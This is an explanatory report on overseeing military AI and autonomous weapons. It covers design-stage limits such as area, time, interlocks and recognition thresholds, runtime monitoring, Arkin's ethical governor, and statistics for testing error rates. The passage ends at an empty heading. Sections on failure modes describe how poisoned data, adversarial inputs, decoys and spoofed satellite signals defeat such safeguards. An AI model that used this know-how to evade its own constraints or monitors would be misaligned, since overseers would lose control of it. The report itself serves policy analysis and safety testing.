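# Oversight of military AI systems: limits set in design and monitoring during operation

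## What does it mean to oversee a military AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find and rank targets, steer weapons and, in some weapons, decide when to fire. Overseeing such a system, in the broad sense that soldiers and diplomats use, means keeping it within the limits that its makers, its commanders and the law have set. People can restrict what the system is able to do before anyone uses it, for example by fitting a mechanical stop that keeps a naval gun from pointing at its own ship. They can also watch the system while it operates and step in when something goes wrong, as a sailor does when monitoring a console, ready to switch the system off.

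### The systems in question

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by a person. The wording quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon still counts as autonomous if someone is watching it and ready to switch it off.

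The usual example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that when too many missiles are coming at the ship, an operator can switch on an algorithm that picks them out and shoots at them automatically. Horowitz says about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous systems since the early 1980s, often running on fixed rules rather than modern AI. Autonomy in weapons therefore long predates modern AI and does not depend on it.

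In September 2026, after more than ten years of talks, a UN expert group in Geneva agreed on its own characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers any combination of weapons and technical components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by an operator. The group's earlier drafts (the rolling text) had described the combination as "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), sees a difficulty with the new phrase. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the sensor that spots the target and the launcher that fires may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which components make up the weapon. This is a problem for lawyers, and also for engineers, who need to know which components to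 limit or monitor.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. US Central Command used one, the Maven Smart System, during an American operation named Epic Fury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn distinguish between the decision to start an operation, the targeting process in which staff choose what to strike, and the use of a particular weapon on a particular target. Decision-support software is used in the targeting process, and they insist that it is not a weapon. They are right, but that doesn't make it less of a worry. Schneider, summing up his conversation with Horowitz, places the real risk less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough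 independent checking is called automation bias.

A software agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal in ordinary words, then plans and carries out the steps, often by operating other software. Unlike a decision-support system, it acts on its own conclusions, though it need not fire anything. There are few public military examples. The closest is a contest to develop voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the Pentagon launched this $100 million prize challenge in 2026, and SpaceX and Anthropic reportedly made pitches. Such software would turn a commander's spoken order into instructions for many drones, so one misread order could affect all of them. Horowitz and Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, are doubtful about putting language models into weapons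 at all. They do not yet see what the models would add in combat, and they expect them to greatly increase the testing a weapon needs.

### An invented example

Militaries keep most of the relevant figures secret, so the calculations later in this report use an invented case. A commander sends twenty loitering munitions to search a 10 km by 10 km square for missile launchers. A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. The square contains 1,000 vehicles. Each munition flies at 50 metres a second, and one supervisor is responsible for all twenty.

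At that speed, a munition crosses the square in 200 seconds. If the twenty munitions divide the area evenly, each has 5 square kilometres to search and an average of fifty vehicles to sort through.

### In, on and off the loop

Most discussions of human involvement use a metaphor from control engineering. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, a person can watch engagements and stop them. With the human off the loop, no person is involved after activation. The twenty munitions could fit any of these descriptions, and the difference might be one software setting that requires approval before each attack, allows attacks unless the supervisor stops them, or allows attacks without any human input.

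The labels are convenient shorthand for whether a person has a role in the process after activation, but they leave open when and how anyone exercises judgment.

The first difficulty is the timing of human judgment. In an interview with Schneider, Horowitz gives the example of a missile that homes on radar. A pilot decides that a radar is a legitimate target and launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. No human supervises the missile after launch, so the pilot would be labelled "off the loop". But the pilot did judge the target before launch, and Horowitz classes the missile as only semi-autonomous. He concedes that the radar may be on top of a school. The Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone in use in Ukraine, raises the same difficulty. According to Transformer, a person selects the target and the drone can then carry out the rest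 of the attack, including the final strike. There may therefore be no one supervising if a civilian walks into view after the target is selected.

A person can be in the loop without having a real chance to exercise judgment. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes arrangements in which a person's whole job is to approve what the computer has already decided, in a system that was never designed to use that person's judgment. A supervisor who gets one blurred picture, two buttons and no time to look at anything else is in the loop by any definition, but has little basis for judging whether to approve.

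Manheim and Homewood trace part of the problem to the idea of the loop itself. The loop comes from the American strategist John Boyd, who divided action into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Schemes that rank systems by level of autonomy concentrate on deciding and acting, but Boyd put nearly all of the complexity in orienting, or working out what one is looking at. The failures that critics of these schemes describe, such as a supervisor losing situational awareness, mostly happen at that stage, and a button to approve or reject an action does not correct them.

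### Constraints, monitoring and the order of events

Separating safeguards set before a system acts from those carried out while it operates avoids some of this confusion. A design-stage constraint is a limit on what a system can do, set before it acts through its specification, training, software, hardware or pre-mission settings. Runtime monitoring is the observation of a system by software or people while it operates, to detect a fault and intervene. Software on the munitions that blocks any attack outside the square would be a design-stage constraint, while the supervisor would be doing runtime monitoring by seeing one of them turn towards a bus and aborting the dive.

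Both have their place in a longer sequence, which starts years before an attack and continues after it.

| Stage | What people do | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Decide what the system is for and what it must not do | Missile launchers only |
| Training | Fit the recognition software to examples | Labelled images of launchers, trucks and buses |
| Testing | Try the system under realistic conditions | Flights over a range with decoys on it |
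| Legal review | Check that forces can use the weapon lawfully | Lawyers study the error rates from the tests |
| Mission planning | Choose the settings for one attack | The commander draws the square and sets a time limit |
| Operation | Watch, and intervene if necessary | The supervisor follows twenty munitions |
| Investigation | Work out what happened and why | Investigators read the logs after a wrong strike |

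Testing and legal review show whether the limits hold and are good enough, but add no limits themselves. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states parties to review the legality of every new weapon. Runtime monitoring belongs to the operation stage. Investigation comes too late for the people under the attack, though its findings can inform the next specification. In practice, a system can also return to an earlier stage. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the services to watch for changes in design or surroundings that call for new tests.

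Mission settings count as constraints here because the commander fixes them before the first munition acts, and they then work without anyone watching. They are hard to classify because the commander, rather than the designers, chooses the square, perhaps an hour before launch, and tomorrow's square will be different, so drawing it looks like part of running the operation. Redrawing the square while the munitions are in the air, however, is an intervention. It depends on somebody having noticed a reason to do it and on a radio link that still works.

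Researchers on civil AI divide oversight in much the same way. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human involvement during design, at run time and in the later inspection of errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) further divides the run-time stage into monitoring and intervening. Both papers adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must know enough about the system to recognise a failure, have the power to change what it does, be in control of his or her own actions (which exhaustion or a threat can prevent) and intend to do the job properly. Neither paper is about weapons, but the conditions readily apply to them. For example, if jamming cuts the link to the munitions, the supervisor still has the knowledge and the intention but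 loses the power to change what the munitions do.

### Control and oversight

Some authors use "oversight" in a narrower sense, as distinct from "control". They define control as the power to direct or stop something, and oversight as observation, with or without a later intervention. Manheim and Homewood adapt this distinction to AI from writing on company boards. In their version, control works before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either belongs to policy and management or comes after the event, and often serves to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one.

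Oversight and control can each exist without the other. The software that blocks attacks outside the square controls the munitions even if no one is watching. A supervisor with a live map but no abort button has oversight without control, and can only record what happened. This supports the paper's most useful claim, that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs some control. Runtime monitoring, as defined above, combines the two because it includes both watching the system and stopping it.

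An organisation has some choice about whether to count a human supervisor as part of a system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. A manager can describe it as one system that includes a person, or as a machine overseen by a separate person. They accept either description if the organisation states which it has chosen and how the supervision is supposed to work. The choice matters more for weapons, because a missed error is a failure of the system that the military designed and tested if the supervisor is part of that system, but looks much more like one person's negligence if the supervisor is outside it.

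The paper also gives the basic reason for wanting both kinds of safeguard. Control in advance works only for limits that somebody can write down. Engineers can leave a car's fuel injection to run unsupervised because they know the whole mechanism and every condition it will meet. When the surroundings change, or the limits are incomplete, judgment is needed during operation. It is easy to code a ban on attacks outside a given square, but hard to code a ban on attacks that would harm too many civilians for what they gain, which is close to the actual legal rule.

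### The law behind the safeguards

Three rules of the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) matter most here. They bind states and people, regardless of the machine they use.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain the attacker expects. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch defines both in nearly the same way in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. To spare civilians, the rule of precautions in attack requires planners and attackers to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that do less harm, give warning where circumstances allow, and call off the attack if the target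 turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

In the invented example, distinction mostly means telling a launcher from a lorry, and a military can measure before the mission how often the software gets that right. Proportionality is harder to prepare for. If a launcher stands beside a clinic, whether an attack would be excessive depends on how many people are in the clinic and how much military advantage destroying the launcher would bring that day, and no training image contains either fact. Precautions are needed both before and after launch, because verifying targets starts in planning, while an attack can be called off only once it is under way. If nobody can recall the munitions, all the precautions have to be taken before launch.

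Campaigners and many governments want to add the standard of meaningful human control to these rules. It would require people to keep enough control over force to understand it, direct it and answer for its effects. How much control is enough remains in dispute, as does the stage at which people must exercise it. The Geneva report of September 2026 affirms the need for human control and judgment, but Human Rights Watch notes with regret in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final version no longer mentions design and development.

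## What can be fixed in the design before a system is used?

The commander who sends out the twenty loitering munitions relies on limits that differ greatly in reliability. A time limit holds as long as a clock works. The recognition software passes over buses most of the time in places that resemble its training images. Three other kinds of limit fall between these two in reliability: physical safety devices, rules in a formal language that software can check, and thresholds for the recognition score required before a munition dives.

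### Area, time, numbers and targets

The simplest limits are those a commander can enter as mission settings. The UN expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake on its own. *Autonomous weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the Geneva Conventions, has a similar list and adds limits on the situation of use, such as allowing a weapon only where there are no civilians. No treaty requires these limits yet. States agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument, but they left its legal force open, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

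An area limit is easy to build. The software stores the corners of the permitted square, compares them with the target's position and blocks the munition's dive if the target is outside. This prevents attacks on any point that the munition's own instruments place outside the square, but if the instruments are wrong, the munition could still attack a target that is actually outside it.

A time limit needs only a clock, and its main use is to stop a weapon from operating after the commander's judgment is out of date. A commander who studied a square at noon has a fair idea of what is in it at ten past, but much less of one by evening. The ICRC gives this kind of reason for limiting duration, area and scale, saying that such limits help a person judge a specific attack. A time limit does not confine a munition to a particular area, since a munition travelling at 50 metres a second covers 90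 kilometres in half an hour.

A limit on the number of engagements caps the number of wrong strikes, however badly the recognition software performs. Each munition can explode only once, so twenty munitions can make at most twenty strikes. To lower the limit to ten, the crew could arm only ten munitions, or all twenty could share a running count by radio, though jamming could interrupt it.

Target type is harder to limit, because no sensor measures whether an object is an enemy missile. Sensors measure speed, heat, shape or a radio signal, and engineers have to pick readings that usually go with the intended target. *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen) describes two naval guns, the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, for which operators set minimum and maximum values for speed and angle of approach. The guns will also destroy a friendly target that fits those values. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition,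 checks radar signals against a database and dives at the source of those that are not friendly. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) objects that the radar may be on a school, and Horowitz concedes the same objection for the missile he discusses. A limit on target type therefore guarantees only that the target matches a profile, and the target may still not be what the commander intended.

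Schraagen finds these parameters reassuring because people choose them. In his view, the autonomy of every current weapon is therefore "bounded", and a loitering munition differs from a guided missile only in degree. He is right that people set the bounds, but the difference in degree matters. A pilot who fires a guided missile has picked one target, while the commander who drew the square may not have looked at any of the 1,000 vehicles in it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the stricter view that human input in earlier phases cannot replace control by the person using the weapon.

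### Interlocks and self-deactivation

An interlock physically prevents an action until some condition holds. For instance, a munition's firing circuit might stay open for the first twenty seconds of flight, so that the warhead cannot explode within a kilometre of the crew who launched it. The interlock works even if the targeting software has a bug, because it sits between the software and the warhead. However, it can respond only to things a simple device can measure, such as time, height, bearing or the turn of a key, so it cannot identify a vehicle as a bus.

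*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes putting far more into hardware. Rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) and mission plans would become executable clauses, which a legal officer would review and the chips would then enforce. For some classes of attack, the weapon would also need a separate "allow" from the interlock of each designated officer, so that one compromised component could not authorise force. The paper uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone as its worked example and leaves lethal weapons to a second paper. Requiring several independent permissions is the stronger half of the idea, because enforcing clauses in silicon makes even badly written ones hard to bypass.

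Self-deactivation covers the case where a munition finds nothing to attack. The rolling text would have states ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in good time, that the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself, or both. Only the built-in mechanism works without a radio link. The clause sets no acceptable failure rate, and the risk of at least one failure grows with the size of the swarm. If none of the twenty munitions found a target and each mechanism had a 2% chance of failing (an invented figure), the chance of at least one live warhead being left in the square would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about one in three.

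### Rules that software can check

Engineers can write some limits in a formal language strict enough for a program to test whether a plan obeys them. One such limit might be "At every moment, if the aiming point is within 500 metres of a listed hospital, do not dive." *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) calls this kind of statement a constraint because it specifies what must not happen, whereas most rules specify which actions are available in which context.

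A program on board can test each proposed attack against the constraint. Before the mission, engineers can also use model checking, a technique that searches every state a model of the software can reach for one that breaks the rule. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* cites its use on the plans of an autonomous aircraft. If the search finds no such state, it provides a strong guarantee about the model, but engineers still need to test whether the real weapon behaves like the model. The guarantee also assumes that the inputs are correct. Even a verified rule that protects listed hospitals would not protect a clinic that opened last week and is missing from the list.

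### Recognition thresholds

Recognition software gives each vehicle a score, and the munition dives only if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer wrong strikes but more missed launchers. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 vehicles in the square are launchers, and the engineers offer two settings.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of launchers flagged | 95% | 80% |
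| Share of other vehicles flagged | 2% | 0.2% |
| Launchers flagged, out of 10 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Other vehicles flagged, out of 990 | 19.8 | about 2 |
| Launchers as a share of all flagged vehicles | about a third | about four in five |

At the loose setting, two out of three flagged vehicles are not launchers, even though the software finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags only 2% of other vehicles. With 10 launchers and 990 other vehicles in the area, it flags on average about 20 other vehicles and 9.5 launchers. The proportion of launchers in the area (the base rate) matters as much as the software. If the munitions are moved to a square with one launcher among 1,000 vehicles, even the strict setting flags an average of 0.8 launchers and 2 other vehicles. A designer can therefore report error rates from tests but cannot promise what share of strikes will be correct.

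A designer also cannot work out which setting is right. If there are enough munitions to attack everything flagged, going from the strict setting to the loose one destroys 1.5 more launchers and hits about 18 more vehicles of other kinds. The loose setting is therefore better only if the benefit of destroying a launcher is more than about twelve times the harm of hitting another vehicle. Test flights cannot show whether it is, because that depends on what the launchers would fire at, whether the other vehicles are army lorries or school buses, and how much risk to strangers the attacker may accept to protect its own side. The threshold is thus a policy choice, even when it is entered as a number in the weapon's configuration file.

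The commander in the example has only twenty munitions, which makes the strict setting better by any standard. If each munition dives at a different flagged vehicle, in whatever order the vehicles turn up, the loose setting uses all twenty munitions and destroys about 6.5 launchers and 13.5 other vehicles. The strict setting destroys 8 launchers and 2 other vehicles, with ten munitions left over.

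Engineers know the error curve, and the commander has the best estimate of how many launchers there are and what surrounds them. Neither has obvious authority to set the ratio of B to C. Armed forces settle comparable questions at a higher level. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the American non-combatant casualty value, which serves as a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. It would be sensible for a senior authority, with legal advice, to fix the loosest setting allowed and let commanders tighten it but never relax it. The law also restricts the choice, whatever the calculation shows, because a commander who expects two out of three dives to hit something other than a launcher can hardly claim to have verified the targets.

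The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in Communications of the ACM (2015) that robots can act conservatively when identification is uncertain, because they do not need to protect themselves. A nervous soldier at a checkpoint, by contrast, may shoot early to stay alive. This is a reason to expect strict settings from machines, but the commander still has to protect the troops within range of the launcher and so faces pressure for a looser setting.

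### Behaviour that comes from training

Training produces both the recognition software and its error rates. ARI, a US policy group, contrasts this software with older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot, whose if-then instructions engineers can trace from input to output. A training program adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on thousands of pictures. The resulting decision rule is spread across those numbers rather than written as instructions, so the code has no line describing a launcher or forbidding attacks on buses that a lawyer could ask to see.

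Training on more pictures of buses will usually make the model better at ignoring them, but it will still make some errors, and there is no guarantee that it will ignore a bus in camouflage netting. Training makes a behaviour more likely without ensuring it, and the limits that commercial developers train into language models have the same weakness. Designers can compensate by putting harder limits around the trained part. If the model starts mistaking every lorry for a launcher, the munitions will still attack nothing outside the square and stop at twenty.

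Designers can also freeze the model before the mission. The rolling text would bar a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. Schraagen thinks commanders would themselves reject a weapon that rewrites its own rules, because they could not predict what it would do.

### Which legal rules can become limits

A legal rule is easy to turn into a design limit when it depends on something a sensor can measure or a person can list. For example, a system can be limited to attacking inside a set area or only targets with a certain radar signature, and it can be barred from attacking near certain buildings. The general rule of distinction between civilians and combatants is much harder to build in. Sharkey, a professor of robotics who wants a ban on autonomous targeting, points out that a computer needs every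 element of a procedure spelled out, and that the law never spells out what a civilian is. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and Additional Protocol I of 1977 defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. That definition gives a programmer little to code, although people can work with it.

Conduct is even harder to identify. A soldier can surrender by raising both hands, waving a shirt or just sitting down, and from then on nobody may attack him. A civilian who picks up a weapon loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, but a farmer might carry a rifle to guard his sheep, and a boy might pick one up to sell it. A camera would show a person with a rifle in all three cases. The difference is intention, which soldiers infer, often wrongly, from the surroundings and from what happened a minute earlier.

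Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm, and US forces already have software for it. In his example, a strike near a school with 200 children might kill fifty instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all, which means weighing those deaths against a military advantage that depends on the rest of the campaign. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, find that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into their systems, and doubt that it is technically possible. An upper limit on expected deaths would be simple to code, but it could only supplement the proportionality judgment, because a strike below the limit can still be unlawful if the target has little military value.

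The ICRC's proposals largely avoid the rules that are hard to apply by keeping weapons out of situations where those rules matter. ICRC (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, which removes most of the difficulty of recognising surrender and of telling farmers with rifles from fighters. The ICRC had earlier suggested allowing only targets that are military by nature, such as missile launchers, and not a lorry that becomes a target because of its cargo. Where there are no civilians, there is also very little to weigh when judging proportionality. This is the soundest use of design limits in the debate, but it makes the weapons much less useful to militaries, which could not use them in the running example's square because of its ordinary traffic.

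The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law selected issues* makes clear that limits set in design only help people meet a duty that stays with them, however much of the law engineers encode.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin made the best-known attempt to put the law of war into software. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology generally gets credit for the first program to reason explicitly about ethics. The group demonstrated its ethical governor in simulation. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within its limits.

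When the software proposes an attack, the governor first turns sensor and map data into short statements, such as "target within kill zone" or "target near a cultural landmark", and checks them against a set of prohibitions. Prohibitions from the law of war are stored in permanent memory and can be changed only with a special two-key permission, while those from the rules of engagement change with each mission. The governor blocks any attack that would break a prohibition, and it blocks all other attacks unless a rule requires them. Last, it searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm, and checks the result against a table with five grades of military necessity and four of collateral damage. For a target with grade 2 necessity, for example, the table permits low damage but not medium.

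In one simulated test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another test, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

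Sharkey's main objection is that the governor cannot observe the world directly. It depends on other software to report correctly that a figure is a soldier or that a building is a hospital, and in 2012 nobody had such software. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also raises the question of how anyone could ensure that the robot classifies the situation correctly. The objection is sound, and Arkin's group had conceded its premise by naming accurate recognition as a major assumption of the research. Sharkey goes too far when he adds that the governor has no inference engine, since the prototype ran its rules through a small logic interpreter. But the interpreter's conclusions are reliable only if the statements it receives are correct. For example, the governor's procedure includes a branch for targets who have surrendered or are wounded, which directs friendly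 forces to take them prisoner. Nearly all of the difficulty is in recognising the surrender, since the branch itself took only a few lines to write.

Arkin told Robohub that the logic did not have to go deep, because the rules are so explicit in many cases. That is true of the rules protecting cemeteries and hospitals, but not of proportionality. The search for a release point solves Sharkey's easy problem. The governor handles the hard one with the table, whose values the group called purely hypothetical, and a grade of necessity supplied from outside the system. It therefore applies a judgment that somebody made earlier about a whole class of targets, and nobody weighs the particular convoy against the particular taxi.

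*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) identifies another gap. Governors assess single actions or short plans, so twenty strikes could each count as low damage but together flatten a neighbourhood. The paper proposes keeping a running total of how far the system's behaviour has strayed from what is acceptable.

Sharkey also objects to the word "ethical". If the law made a care-home owner install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature, the residents would stay warm, but nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because the people who required it made the moral decision. The same is true of the governor, and a buyer who hears it called "ethical" may expect it to exercise judgment when it only applies a list of prohibitions.

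Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use the architecture. His group later rebuilt it for health care, to monitor exchanges between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The architecture's layout has lasted, with a separate gate that engineers can examine without understanding everything behind it. *Mechanical Conscience* describes how other researchers later developed formal methods for verifying the decisions of such governors.

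### How constraints fail

A system can pass every check and still cause harm if its specification is wrong. Intel proposed a precise set of safety rules for driverless cars. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer (2020) translated these rules into a logic of obligations and derived undesirable consequences from them. Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which describes what happens over time. Shea-Blymyer argues that temporal logic alone is the wrong tool for reasoning about what a system ought to do. The specification for the munitions could contain a much simpler mistake. If the area limit tests only the aiming point, a munition may dive at a lorry five metres inside the boundary and throw fragments into the village on the other side. Designers could fix this by adding a margin for the blast, but only if they foresaw the problem.

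Unfamiliar conditions mostly affect the trained parts of a system. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also warn that engineers who keep tuning a model against tests in one region, such as temperate Europe, can make it worse in other regions that its training covered. Collecting more data helps only up to a point, because it is almost impossible for a dataset to capture every aspect of a battlefield, as Assaad and Dorsey argue.

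ARI stresses that these failures come without warning, because the model's outputs remain confident when they are wrong. Suppose dust raises the rate at which the strict setting wrongly flags vehicles from 0.2% to 2%. The munitions would then flag 8 launchers and about 20 other vehicles, a slightly worse result than under the loose setting the commander rejected. The threshold in the software would be the same, and the supervisor's screen might show nothing unusual.

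An enemy can cause such failures on purpose. ARI lists poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model misread its surroundings, and electronic warfare. Older tricks, such as decoys, also work. Twenty convincing plywood launchers could use up all twenty munitions. An enemy can also exploit hard limits because they are predictable. If the munitions never attack within 500 metres of a hospital, an enemy who finds this out will park launchers beside one. A transmitter sending false satellite signals can shift the munitions' apparent position by several kilometres, so that they search the next town even though the area check is working as designed.

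## How can a military test that the design limits hold?

Engineers use "verification" to mean showing that a system meets its specification, and "validation" to mean showing that the specification was right, so that a system that meets it does the intended job where people will use it. An area check that false satellite signals can fool still meets its specification, so it passes verification but fails validation.

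### Who tests what

The manufacturer's engineers do most of the verification, and government testers check their results while the design can still change. The area check is fairly easy to verify. The engineers can test it with thousands of positions on either side of each boundary and confirm that it blocks every position outside. They can also read the code, since only a few lines produce the answer.

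Validation needs people who know the military task the system will perform. If a specification sets an area limit with no margin for the blast, tests written from that specification would not reveal the mistake, but an artillery officer who knows how far fragments fly might spot it quickly.

In operational testing, ordinary troops use the finished weapon in conditions as close to combat as a test range allows. This reveals problems that engineers rarely see at their benches, such as a tired crew entering the corner coordinates of the weapon's permitted area in the wrong order. In the United States, each service has its own organisation for this work, and a central Pentagon office oversees the most important tests.

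Military lawyers conduct the legal weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but carries out an equivalent review under its own policy, and Assaad and Dorsey think the duty arguably binds states outside the Protocol too. Approval can be conditional. Lawyers might clear the twenty munitions for open desert but not for towns, and that restriction would then become a mission setting. Senior officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 also use the test results and the legal opinion.

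### What a lawyer needs to see

A lawyer reviewing an artillery shell can work from measurements of its accuracy and blast, which stay the same throughout its service. Software that has learned from examples provides far fewer stable measurements. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), writes that reviewing such a weapon depends on whether its software is predictable, explainable and traceable. For the munitions, the lawyers would want to know how often the software flags a bus at dusk, in dust or under jamming. They would also want to know what in the picture caused the flag, which version of the model produced it, and which images that version was trained on.

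The cause of a flag is the hardest of these to show, because the trained model contains no readable rule. Assaad and Dorsey conclude that models whose reasoning nobody can question are ill-suited to military decisions. Applied strictly, that conclusion would exclude the munitions' recognition software and most of its modern competitors. A less strict reviewer could accept an unexplained model within firm limits on area, time and numbers if its measured error rates were low enough. The legal opinion would then depend entirely on the tests.

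Many commercial autonomy packages use proprietary algorithms, and Mako notes that this limits how thoroughly a government can examine them. The US Air Force has partly addressed the problem with a government-owned architecture whose common interfaces let software from different companies run on the same aircraft. Mako expects logs from simulations and test flights, which trials of such aircraft began to produce in 2026, to make review easier. The logs should help with traceability, but they record only what the software did with the readings it received. A reviewer without the code or the model's internal numbers cannot search for readings that would make the software behave differently. The government has the most leverage before it signs a contract, and Assaad and Dorsey want states to make demonstrated compliance a condition of purchase.

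### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the testers show the recognition software n vehicles that are not launchers, and it flags none of them. The true false-alarm rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, so any higher rate would have produced a clean run less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for small p gives

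p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

To show a false-alarm rate below 0.2%, the figure for the strict setting, the testers therefore need about 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 trials without a false alarm. A manageable programme of thirty flights, each over a new set of about fifty vehicles, would provide that many trials.

But a rate of 0.2% still means about two wrong flags per mission. A commander who would tolerate one wrong flag in a hundred missions needs a rate of about one in 100,000. To show that, testers need about 300,000 trials without a wrong flag, or 6,000 flights, and a test range probably could not supply that many different vehicles.

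Software that meets the requirement can also fail the test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, half of what the requirement allows, it has only about a 22% chance (0.999¹⁵⁰⁰) of completing 1,500 trials without a false alarm. Testers can allow for one or two false alarms by running more trials. With one false alarm, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so showing the same 0.2% takes roughly 2,400 trials. With two, it takes about 3,150. Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance, because a developer who can stop whenever the running total looks good will eventually pass.

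The formula also assumes that trials are independent. A team could film thirty lorries fifty times each and report 1,500 trials. If the software gives the same answer for every film of the same lorry, the team has in effect run only thirty trials, and the upper limit is about 10%. An overall figure can also hide a higher false-alarm rate in some conditions. If only 50 of 1,500 trials without a false alarm took place in dust, the upper limit for dusty conditions is 6%, so the tests could not rule out a tenfold rise in false alarms there.

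The same arithmetic applies to mechanical parts. Showing that a self-deactivation device fails less than 2% of the time takes about 150 trials without a failure, and some of those trials may each use up a munition. The area check avoids most of this testing because engineers can examine its logic directly and need trials mainly for the navigation equipment that supplies its data.

### Simulation and the enemy

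A simulator can present a munition with 300,000 vehicles overnight, in snow, smoke or failing light. Testers can also connect its real computer to simulated sensors, which catches hardware faults that a purely software model would miss. In December 2025, Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended that the Pentagon require repeated rounds of testing supported by digital twins, computer models that engineers keep matched to a real system.

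Simulation is best at finding failures. When a simulated munition dives at a bus, engineers can replay the moment, change one thing at a time and then repeat the case on a real range. Simulation is much weaker as proof that failures are rare, because 300,000 clean runs limit the failure rate only in the simulator, and someone must still show that the simulator matches the world. Suppose engineers re-create 150 sightings from live flights, and the software gives the same answer in the simulator as it did in flight every time. By the same 3/n rule, simulator and reality could still disagree in up to 2% of cases, which is far too many to support a claim of one error in 100,000. Assaad and Dorsey add that simulations cannot fully reproduce the changing conditions of battle, especially where civilians come and go.

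The weakest assumption is that the trials are representative. The 3/n rule holds if the vehicles in the square come from the same mix as those in the tests, but an enemy will try to change that mix. Suppose the software's only weakness is that it wrongly flags flatbed lorries loaded with long pipes, and such lorries make up one in a thousand of the test vehicles. The measured error rate would be only 0.1%. An enemy who discovers the weakness can send fifty of these lorries down the road, and the software will flag every one. The error rate in operation could then be far higher than the rate correctly measured in the tests.

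More trials of the same kind do not solve this problem. Testers can instead use a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to fool the weapon with paint, netting, decoys and jamming. This produces a valuable list of tricks that worked, but no error rate. If the red team finds nothing, it may not have been imaginative enough. A sensible commander would treat the error rate in a test report as the rate against an enemy who has not yet adapted.

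### After an update

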